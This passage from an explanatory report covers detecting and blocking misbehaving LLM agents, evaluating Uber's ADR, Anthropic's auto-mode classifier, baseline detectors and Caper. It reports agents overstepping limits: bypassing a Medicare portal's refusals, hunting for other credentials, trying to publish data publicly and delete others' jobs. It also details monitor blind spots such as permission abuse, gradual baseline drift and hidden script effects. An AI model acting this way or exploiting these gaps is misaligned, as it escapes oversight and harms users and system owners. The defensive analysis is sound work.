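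The high precision depends heavily on the share of abnormal sessions in the test data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors and estimated that about half of the TraceAegis test sessions were abnormal. That estimate implies a false positive rate of about 3% for the best clinic result. If only 2% of sessions were abnormal, the same detector's precision would fall from 97% to about 37%.

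Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that the company's testers created. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this trial, so it is unclear how often the detector would have interrupted normal work.

All three agents follow a largely fixed routine, which suits the method. A sales agent that writes renewal summaries also has such a routine, but an agent that investigates why customers are leaving does not. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) says that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so somebody has to collect known-good sessions for every new job.

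With this method, new sessions can add relationships between tools but cannot remove old ones. If a harmful session gets into the normal data by mistake, its sequence of calls will count as normal until somebody rebuilds the baseline.

### Microsoft's detections for agents

Companies can also buy a service that establishes the baseline for them. Microsoft Entra ID Protection, which looks for compromised accounts, determines an agent's normal activity and monitors the agent for anomalies. It covers agents with identities on Microsoft's platform for agents, so it would miss the unregistered agents described earlier. Microsoft's documentation from May 2026 lists six detections.

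| Detection | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent requests resources it does not usually access |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach a resource without permission |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a person whose account already counts as risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator reports that somebody has compromised the agent |
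| Threat intelligence | The agent's activity fits an attack pattern that Microsoft knows |

Only unfamiliar resource access and sign-in spikes clearly depend on the agent's history. The others would work on its first day.

All six detections were offline, meaning they ran after the event. A company can set a policy that blocks agents with a high risk level, and when an administrator confirms that an agent is compromised, its risk level automatically rises to high. The policy can then stop the agent's next request, but not the one that triggered the detection.

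The documentation does not include a false positive rate or recall for any of the detections, or specify how much history a baseline needs. Customers therefore have to measure false positives and missed detections on their own agents before relying on the alarms.

The sales agent's request for the whole table would probably trigger none of Entra's six detections. The agent uses the customer database every day, needs only one sign-in for the query, and has valid permission. Entra's detections cover where and how often an agent signs in, so the company would also need a baseline for data volume in the database or gateway.

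### The Medicare portal: 54 days to detection

The Australian government portal mentioned earlier publishes statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent that broke into it on 18 June 2026 belonged to OpenAI. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was doing its research as part of an internal evaluation. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the restrictions and wrote files to an internal server.

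OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, while investigating misbehaviour by its models. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, after another 30 days by writing to a public mailbox. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also look at why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

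The two organisations could have built different baselines. OpenAI, which ran the agent, could have compared its actions with those of other research agents. The government had no history for the agent, which was one of many visitors to a public website. But it could have kept a baseline for the files, as FACADE does for documents. If only staff normally open a file, a request from outside is unusual whoever makes it. Refused requests followed by a successful one are also suspicious, and can be detected without a baseline. Public accounts do not explain how the agent got in or what the portal logged, so it is hard to say whether either check would have worked.

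### New agents and agents that change

A new agent has no past behaviour to compare with. The scoring formula above gives it 3.91 for each of the 50 resources. After ten requests, a resource it has never used scores only slightly higher, at 4.09, and the score becomes informative only after hundreds of requests. A company could start with the baseline of similar agents. It could also use a description of the agent's job, as *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) does with a profile of each agent's intended purpose.

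Even a long history of requests can become useless if the company replaces the model behind the agent. The new model might fetch data in a different order or check its work with twice as many queries. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that the old baseline could then produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. It proposes that the company suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one before restarting the agent. This is the safest approach, but it would disrupt a company whose forty account managers depend on the agent.

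The company also needs to know when the model has changed. Some providers update a model without changing the name that customers use to request it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A company should therefore request a fixed version of the model if it can, so that it can choose when its baselines go out of date.

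An agent can change even if its model stays the same. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes agents that depend on text files for their skills and their memory of earlier sessions. Users add skills and the memory grows, so an agent that was trustworthy one month needs to be evaluated again later.

New tools can also cause false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on examples of hijacked and harmless sessions, then hid the names of all the tools to simulate new ones. One detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the rate for another, which uses the order of calls, rose from under 5% to 74%. On a different collection of agent sessions, none of the trained detectors distinguished hijacked sessions from harmless ones better than chance. A vendor's result on its own test data is therefore weak evidence that a detector will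 work in another company.

Change affected FACADE much less. A version that Google had trained a year before the simulated attacks performed about as well as a recent one at the low false positive rates that matter, despite reorganisations and new projects. One likely reason is that FACADE receives updated information about each employee's colleagues every day, so it does not have to learn a transferred employee's habits from scratch. A system that monitors agents will need an equally reliable source of information about each agent's current job.

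### Shared accounts and gradual drift

A shared account can hide differences between the people who use it. Suppose the forty account managers' shared account has made 1,000 requests, 25 of them for the contract archive, all from the one manager who works with old contracts. The scoring formula then gives an archive request a score of 3.70, whichever manager it comes from. If each manager instead has a separate baseline of 25 requests, and all of hers were for the archive, an archive request scores 1.06 for her and 4.32 for a colleague who has never used it.

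Separate baselines distinguish the two managers better, but each contains much less data. The colleague's score of 4.32 is well below the 6.96 that a never-used resource scores for an agent with 1,000 requests, so a company can't use the same threshold for both. Tokens that name the agent and the person let a company keep both kinds of baseline and compare them.

Most baselines also need regular updates, or every new project would cause alarms indefinitely. Each update makes the agent's recent behaviour look a little more normal. For the agent with 1,000 past requests, the first request for a new resource scores 6.96, but the eighth scores only 4.88. If the threshold is 5, the alarms then stop, whether or not anybody has looked into them. An agent that gradually takes on unapproved work can therefore make that work look normal. Kantchelian and colleagues found that their system tolerated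 a few harmful events in its training data, but not a large number.

One way to limit this drift is to add an unusual request to the baseline only after someone has approved it. Another is to keep an older baseline and compare it with the current one every few months. Both take people's time, but they catch changes too small to notice from day to day.

Statistical detectors have trouble catching slow activity even over short periods. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) ran 75 login scenarios on a test network, some normal and some suspicious. A widely used detector that looks for departures from past behaviour missed 74.5% of the suspicious scenarios, including 17 of the 20 borderline ones. Many involved several small signs, such as odd timing or repeated attempts, but no single large change. The scenarios did not involve AI agents, but an agent that reads a few extra customer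 records in every task would be hard to detect for the same reason.

### Harmful requests that look ordinary

Some harmful requests look like an agent's normal behaviour. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports on a detector that flagged any session in which an agent retrieved something from its memory and then sent a message. An agent that leaks stored information has to do this, but so does an agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team. The detector flagged 41.2% of 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The harmful and harmless sequences of actions were identical except for the recipient's address, which the detector did not use.

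Adding the address to the baseline would help if the recipient were new, but not if the agent sent one customer's prices to another, since it writes to both every week. FACADE has the same weakness with employees. Kantchelian and colleagues say that it can't detect somebody who misuses files directly relevant to their own work, and that Google relies on other defences for those cases.

The opposite problem arises with the sales agent. Its request for 12,000 rows is extremely unusual, so a volume baseline would flag it whether the account manager had asked for a comparison with every customer or a summary of just one. A detector can only tell these cases apart by reading her instruction, which is in the session record but not in the baseline.

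## Reading session records to see whether actions fit the task

A request can be ordinary for an agent but wrong for its current task. The sales agent reads support tickets every day, so a baseline gives a low score to a request for one customer's tickets even if the task is about another customer.

A session record, the log of one agent task, contains both the user's instruction and the agent's actions, so software can compare them.

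### Testing task fit against baselines

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures how much this comparison adds to a baseline. Shavit works for Silverfort, which sells identity-security software. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then plans which tools the task should need. The plan can also fix some inputs, such as a recipient the user has named. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan. The model writes the plan before the agent has read anything, so a planted instruction can't change it.

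In one example, a user asks who else is attending a networking event and what their email addresses are. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an outside address. When the agent tries to send the email, the code flags the call because the plan includes no email tool.

Shavit combined tasks like this one into long sessions for 12 invented users and compared the plan check with baselines of tool use, inputs and timing. The table shows the share of problem calls each method caught when it was allowed to flag 5% of harmless calls.

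| Problem | Plan check | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions cause harmful calls in a normal session | 76% | 7–11% |
| Another person takes over the session | 5% | 12–24% |
| The work gradually shifts to another person's | 5% | 13–15% |

When a different person took over the agent, the plan check caught 5% of the calls, no better than flagging calls at random. The new person gives the agent new instructions, and the agent's calls fit them. A company therefore needs both the plan check and the baselines, although the baselines caught less than a quarter of the calls even in the cases that suit them.

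The plan check also interrupts a lot of harmless work. On recorded sessions of an older agent, the full version cut the share of successful attacks from 46% to 3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. When Shavit tried the same attack on a newer agent, the agent did not follow the planted instruction in any of 20 runs, so the benefit may be smaller for current models.

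Letting the agent read the user's own data without a check reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged to 32%, and the number of attacks that reached their harmful step did not increase. This works if the harm happens when the agent sends or changes something. The sales agent's request for the whole customer table would go through, and only its visit to the outside website would be checked.

### What Uber records

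Uber reads session records at a much larger scale to monitor its employees' coding agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, Agentic AI Detection and Response. At the time of the paper, the system had been running for over ten months, covered more than 7,200 computers and processed over 10,000 sessions a day. Later conference slides, also titled *ADR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), give a volume of more than 200,000 sessions a day.

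Many companies already have endpoint detection software, which monitors laptops for suspicious files, programs and network connections. It can record that an agent read a password file, but not what the user had asked the agent to do. "The intent, the thing that separates malicious from benign, is invisible," wrote Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, in a post quoted by *It’s 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*

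ADR's sensor, a small program on each laptop, fills this gap by reading the files where coding agents store their sessions. If the sales agent ran on one of these laptops, the sensor might collect the following.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| User prompts | "Write a renewal summary for this customer" |
| Agent reasoning | "Prices for similar customers would help, so I will fetch the full table" |
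| Tool calls and results | A query for the customer table, the 12,000 rows it returned, and a web request |
| Environment | The laptop's software packages and its connections to outside tools |

The outside tools in the last row use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that connects agents to external tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and its permissions and code affect what an agent can do.

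The agent's action in the example seems overeager, because its stated reason is to improve the summary. But that reason is only the agent's own account, so a reviewer should compare it with the tool calls.

It can also be hard to tell who gave an instruction. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, points out that when one agent starts another, the second agent's record labels the first agent's instruction as a message from the user. If the sales agent told a helper to fetch every customer, the helper's query would fit its instruction. Detection software has to link the two records to see that the account manager asked about only one customer.

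### How ADR decides which sessions to flag

Reading every session closely with a strong model would be slow and expensive, so ADR works in two tiers.

1. The sensor sends new session data to Uber's central systems.
2. In the first tier, called triage, a language model looks for warning signs, such as a request for credentials, a change of permissions or a risky combination of ordinary steps. It closes clearly harmless sessions and passes on anything doubtful.
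3. In the second tier, a reasoning model investigates. It can read a tool's source code to find out what the tool really does, look up known attack techniques and check company policies. The model chooses which of these sources to consult.
4. Analysts review the sessions that ADR flags.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a work ticket. If the agent reads the laptop's login keys and then contacts a website, each step might be normal for a developer, but neither has anything to do with summarising a ticket.

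Uber also looks for new attacks before it deploys the detector. A separate system generates variants of known attacks, runs them in a sandbox and adds the most useful ones to the attack descriptions that the second tier uses.

### How ADR performed in its own benchmark

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. The tasks use 133 MCP servers in total and take an average of 28.5 tool calls each. Some tasks come from earlier benchmarks, some malicious ones recreate publicly reported attacks, and a language model wrote many of the harmless ones. They ran ADR and three detectors from other research teams on all 302 tasks.

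| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 260) | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 s |

ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with stored attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a stronger model. GuardAgent checks behaviour against security policies. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines fixed rules with a model that classifies prompts.

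ADR caught the most attacks and was the only detector with no false positives. But zero false positives out of 260 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 2,000 false alarms a day at Uber's later volume. ADR also had an advantage because the attack descriptions it consults cover the same 17 techniques as the benchmark.

Results also depend heavily on the test. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks but also flagged 21 of 55 harmless tasks. ADR caught all 38 attacks and flagged three of the harmless tasks (5.5%). A company whose agents do different work from Uber's should therefore expect its results to differ from those on both benchmarks.

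Uber's open-source release, *ADR*, includes the sensor, detector and benchmark, with instructions for repeating the evaluation, but leaves out the system that generates new attacks. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a test of ADR or ADR-Bench yet, so all these figures come from the people who built both.

### Why permission abuse is hard to catch

ADR's recall varied widely between types of attack.

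| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Getting an agent to run harmful actions | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | 1 of 5 |
| Getting around security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupting data or the agent's reasoning | 5 of 9 |
| Disrupting services | 4 of 4 |

Permission abuse means using valid permissions to reach data beyond their legitimate purpose, or exceeding those permissions. This category is closest to the sales agent's request for the whole customer table. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but one out of five is a poor result for the problem where session records should be most useful.

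One likely reason is that the usual evidence is missing. The sales agent uses an approved database tool, its source code contains nothing suspicious, and the query doesn't resemble any known attack. The reviewing model has to decide how much data a renewal summary needs, which even account managers might disagree about.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* found a similar weakness in a different detector. That detector caught 87% of sessions in which an attacker had changed both the inputs and the results of tool calls. When the attacker had changed only an input, such as a file path, the detector caught 21 of 57 sessions (37%). A query for all customers also differs from a query for one customer only in its input.

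### What happens without triage or policy lookup

Li and colleagues removed parts of ADR one at a time to find out which mattered. Without triage, every session went to the reasoning model. Recall rose from 0.667 to 0.805, and ADR flagged two harmless tasks. So triage had probably closed about five attacks as harmless, although its instructions were to pass on anything doubtful. The exact number is uncertain because 0.805 corresponds to 33 out of 41 attacks, which suggests that this run left out one of the 42.

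Removing triage also raised the average cost from $0.024 to $0.031 per task and the average time from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. At 200,000 sessions a day, the daily cost would rise from about $4,800 to $6,200, which a company of Uber's size could easily afford. The false positives are a bigger problem, because two in 260 would amount to about 1,500 a day at that volume, and analysts would have to open each one. Triage is therefore more useful for saving analysts' time than for saving money on computing, and a company with few sessions might do better without it.

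The reasoning model's recall fell most, to 0.571, when it lost access to source code. It fell to 0.585 without the descriptions of known attacks, but removing the policy lookup barely changed it (0.675). Li and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need a written policy to recognise most attacks in the benchmark because they break obvious security principles.

Companies still need written policies. Whether account managers may compare prices across all customers depends on the company, and a model can't infer the answer from general knowledge of security. A benchmark with more disputes of this kind would test the policy lookup better.

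### Half of the alerts at Uber were false

At Uber, analysts labelled 34% of ADR's alerts as true positives and 49% as false positives. The remaining 17% were accurate, but the activity was not malicious, mostly because Uber's own security testers were carrying out the attacks. ADR lacked the information that the testers were allowed to do this.

The 34% precision is far below the benchmark's 100%. Li and colleagues explain that ADR-Bench is meant to cover many kinds of attack, whereas in production leaked credentials are relatively common and most other attacks are extremely rare. They also say that many false positives were cautious warnings about complicated but harmless sessions, such as an agent's analysis of a large codebase.

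The rarity of attacks could explain most of the gap. If one session in 1,000 has a real problem and ADR catches two thirds of those sessions, it would produce Uber's mix of true and false alerts by flagging only about one in 1,000 harmless sessions. At that rate, a test with 260 harmless tasks would most likely produce no false alerts.

The point about cautious warnings is a weaker defence, because analysts still had to open those sessions. It mainly suggests that the benchmark needs more harmless tasks that are large and complicated. The labels also can't show how many attacks ADR missed in production, since analysts labelled only the sessions it flagged.

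The alerts showed which problems were common. ADR found hundreds of credentials that had left the company's network by mistake, often because employees or agents had shared them with outside AI services. Hu and colleagues describe prompt injection as "surprisingly rare in production" and give more attention to agents that go beyond their task on their own. In one case, an agent could not log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again, but it searched for other credentials, found login keys and started exploring other development machines. The user's prompt makes these actions much easier to interpret, because without it they look like an intruder's.

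### Hourly collection comes too late to stop a request

The sensor runs once an hour. If it runs at 10:00 and the sales agent copies the customer table at 10:15, ADR has no record of the query until 11:00. By then the agent may have sent the data to an outside website and finished its task. In the AgentDojo test, ADR only detected the attacks, although *It's 11 PM* credits it with blocking all of them.

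An hour is still quick, since more than half of the organisations in Delinea's survey took a day or longer to detect their latest case. The company could revoke the agent's access before it repeats the query, and warn the affected customers. Uber had the teams that owned leaked credentials replace them, but many of the credentials had already been outside the company for some time. Uber therefore added a filter, described in a later section, that checks prompts for credentials before the prompts leave the laptop.

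Running the sensor every minute would shorten the delay, but the agent would still act first. A check can stop the query only if it runs between the agent's request and the database, as the automated reviewers in the next section do.

### Reading files on the laptop or traffic at a gateway

Uber could instead have collected its records at a gateway between its agents, their language models and their tools. Li and colleagues say a gateway is easier to build but requires changes to the agents' software, does not work with streamed responses, and misses much of the context. A tool call at the gateway might contain the query for the customer table but not the account manager's request. Li and colleagues propose that agents attach the original prompt and their reasoning to each tool call, which would let a gateway compare the call with that context in time to block it.

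The laptop sensor depends on each agent's file format, and Hu and colleagues say that new tools with different formats kept arriving at Uber. Uber's *ADR Sensor*, the released version, converts records from several coding agents into one format, but somebody has to update it whenever a format changes. The sensor also can't collect sessions that an agent stores elsewhere or doesn't store at all.

The files are also on the same computer as the agent, where a person or program with enough access could change them. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, one sign of tampering is a tool call that appears in other logs but not in the session record. A gateway's log is useful for this comparison because the agent normally can't edit it. For the sales agent, which works mainly with one database, a company could start with the gateway and add the prompt to each request.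 For coding agents that also change files and run programs on a laptop, the sensor captures information that never passes through a gateway.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

Uber keeps ADR's records for 13 months. Only security staff can access them, and automated scanning removes passwords and similar secrets where possible. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

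These protections matter because people type things into an agent that they don't expect a security team to read. Hu and colleagues say that a significant share of sessions involved personal use, which could include hobby projects or job applications. They recommend monitoring such sessions but not blocking them by default. Employees may accept the monitoring if they know about it in advance, but some will probably move personal questions, and perhaps work questions, to tools that the company can't monitor.

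Session records can also duplicate the data the company is trying to protect. The record of the sales agent's query could include all 12,000 rows, with every customer's contacts and prices. A scanner that removes passwords would leave that data in place, so the security team's archive would become another valuable target for attackers. ADR's published version uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that adopts it has to decide whether those providers may process its session records.

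A company could store less, such as only the tool's name and the length of the response, but attacks would be much harder to detect. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The detector achieved 92% when it could read the text of the inputs and responses, but only 64% when it had just the tool's name, the length of the response and a short numerical code for the inputs.

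Deleting records sooner limits the harm from a leak, but some problems take weeks to discover. OpenAI found its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal after 54 days, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the record before anybody looked for it. One compromise is to have software read the full text soon after the session, delete large tool results within days, and keep the prompts and tool calls longer. Investigators could still see that the sales agent had fetched the whole table to summarize one customer, even after the record's copy of the table was deleted.

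## Automated reviewers that approve or block a request

When the sales agent proposes its query, the agent's software holds it while a reviewer model compares it with the account manager's instructions and a written policy. If the reviewer approves, the software sends the query to the database. Otherwise, the agent receives a refusal and has to find another way or ask.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published details of automated reviewers for their coding agents. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code is called auto mode, and OpenAI's reviewer for Codex is called Auto-review. Both take over most of the approvals a developer would otherwise give by hand, but they review different actions, and their reviewing models read different parts of the session record.

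### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains read-only tools and the narrow commands that a user has allowed, and the second contains edits inside the project folder. Both run without review. Anthropic exempts the edits because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. The third tier contains everything else, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges these actions.

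Anthropic has since added exceptions. According to its *Permission modes* documentation from November 2026, the classifier also reviews changes to certain protected files inside the project folder, and Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside that folder.

A narrow rule can still approve more than its author expected, such as a familiar test command with an unfamiliar option. A company can therefore suspend all the rules that allow shell commands, so that the classifier reviews nearly every command. Each command then has to wait for a decision, which Anthropic describes as trading speed for coverage.

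### A quick decision, then a careful one

Like Uber's ADR, the classifier saves time and money by working in two stages. In stage 1, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. If the model blocks an action, it gets the same material again in stage 2, with an instruction to reason before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the computation from stage 1.

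Stage 2 reviews only the actions that stage 1 blocked, so it cannot catch a harmful action that stage 1 allowed. It can reduce false positives by allowing harmless actions, but it can also add misses by allowing harmful ones.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's own messages and the tool results. For the sales agent, the classifier would receive the request for one customer's renewal summary and the query for the whole table, but not the agent's explanation that similar customers' prices would help or the text of the support tickets.

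Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent can give a persuasive reason for almost anything, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The classifier can usually block the resulting action without reading the instruction. For example, sending the customer table to an unknown website falls outside the account manager's request, whether or not a support ticket suggested it.

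Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It performed worse on a collection of overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The filtering can remove facts the classifier needs. If a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Anthropic now supplies some of the missing facts separately. The classifier reads the project's written instructions for Claude. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. A company can also attach its own notes to a tool's results. A note that the last query returned 12,000 rows would help the classifier judge the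 sales agent's next web request.

Anthropic describes this filtering for the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the review as part of the agent's ordinary model requests. Claude Code refuses an action if the server doesn't return a verdict on it.

Before the agent reads tool results, a separate check scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. To succeed, an attack has to get past this scan, mislead the agent and then produce an action that the classifier approves.

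Auto mode also deals with the problem, described earlier, of a helper agent whose session record labels another agent's instruction as the user's. The classifier reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It reviews the helper's work again at the end, in case the helper was misled by something it read, but at that point it can only add a warning to the helper's report.

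### How a company writes its policy

Part of the classifier's instructions is the same for everyone and explains how to work out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it. The company can edit the rest, which consists of four lists as of the October 2026 documentation.

| List | What it contains | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The code repositories, websites and services that the company trusts | Not applicable |
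| Hard denials | Actions that the classifier should never approve | Nothing in auto mode |
| Soft denials | Risky actions, such as changes to live systems | An exception or a specific request from the user |
| Exceptions | Harmless actions that match a soft denial | Hard denials |

The entries are ordinary sentences. For the sales agent, a company could write a hard denial that blocks it from sending customer prices to outside websites, and a soft denial that blocks it from reading other customers' records during a task about one customer. The account manager could override the soft denial by asking for a comparison with other customers, whereas a fixed limit of 100 rows would not allow such an override.

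Most companies need to fill in only the environment list. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it as trusted, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the list.

Employees can't remove the company's entries from the lists, but they can add personal exceptions, which can override the company's soft denials. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen, because fixed rules run before the classifier. If administrators write their own hard denials without including the defaults, they delete the built-in rule against data exfiltration.

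### Results from March 2026

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
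| Exfiltration attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 reduced mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also let through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions and 39 more of the exfiltration attempts.

The tradeoff makes sense because harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, only about 1% of the actions blocked by stage 1 alone would be overeager, and developers would soon try to switch the reviewer off. With both stages, the share rises to about 17%.

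The 17% miss rate is the most important result and the least certain. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic could include only overeager actions that somebody had noticed, so the miss rate for less conspicuous ones might be higher.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. This is weak evidence because, at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

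### When a vague instruction counts as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which replaces the existing history of the code. The classifier treated the request as consent. In other cases, it counted a user's approval of one action as approval for a later, similar one.

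A reviewer could make the same mistake with the sales agent. It might interpret "Prepare everything we need for the renewal" as covering a comparison with every customer, although the account manager probably meant one customer's contract and tickets.

Anthropic now states that general requests don't count as consent. A user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to force-push, and the approval normally covers one action. These rules are sensible but may not solve the problem, because the March version already had an instruction that "clean up my branches" did not authorise a mass deletion, and the classifier still made this kind of error. Anthropic tried different instructions to correct it and found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

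For an independent test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for maintaining company systems. The goal of each request was clear, but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the decisions of Claude Code's auto mode with their own judgment of what each user had authorised.

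Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. For example, when the usual command for a cleanup task was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files instead.

Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked about 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions were no better than chance. It therefore missed about 70% of unauthorised actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's results. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload. This is reasonable, because they deliberately chose cases where consent is hardest to judge. Most work is clearer, but a company whose employees give agents short, loose instructions should expect a miss rate above 17%.

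Employees can help by stating limits. In an experiment with pairs of harmless tasks, Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt included a statement about consent. The rate of overeager actions rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed the statement (*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026)).

Auto mode also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". Unlike a fixed rule, such a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space, because the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation.

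### Apollo's test and the blocked administrator role

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, mostly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version, including on attacks Anthropic had never received.

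Across both groups of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic hadn't received, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of this group, the new version would have missed about 8%. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

Anthropic does not report how many attacks Apollo used, and it warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo's attacks were malicious, whereas the 52 actions in the March test came from an agent that was trying to help. A lower miss rate on Apollo's attacks therefore doesn't mean the classifier has become better at judging consent.

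The classifier works best on cases like the cloud-administrator incident described earlier. It blocked that role for granting far more than the read-only billing access the user had requested. The mismatch was clear from the user's message and the tool call, so the classifier didn't need the agent's explanation or any tool results.

Anthropic describes two other blocked actions from inside the company. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. These examples show what the classifier can catch, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds because Anthropic chose them.

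### Commands that do more than they seem to

A reviewer that reads a command can't always tell what the command will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database with a script that came with the project. The command may contain only the script's name, while the script also deletes three tables. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can't read this script, because its contents reach the agent only as a tool result, and Claude Code removes tool results from the classifier's input. The classifier could read a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script would appear in the agent's tool calls.

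*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem and a possible solution. Its system, Caper, handles each command in four steps.

1. It saves a copy of the agent's sandbox.
2. It runs the command in the sandbox without network access and records what happens.
3. It gives a reviewing model a short report of changed files, secrets that the command read and connections it attempted.
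4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers used two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 tasks that could lead to harm such as leaked passwords or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, contains 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damages a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command, so only the tool's code differs.

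| Reviewer | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode with a substitute model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

These figures don't measure auto mode as customers use it. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's official software, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They used different software for the tests without a reviewer. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is more reliable because both used the same software and models.

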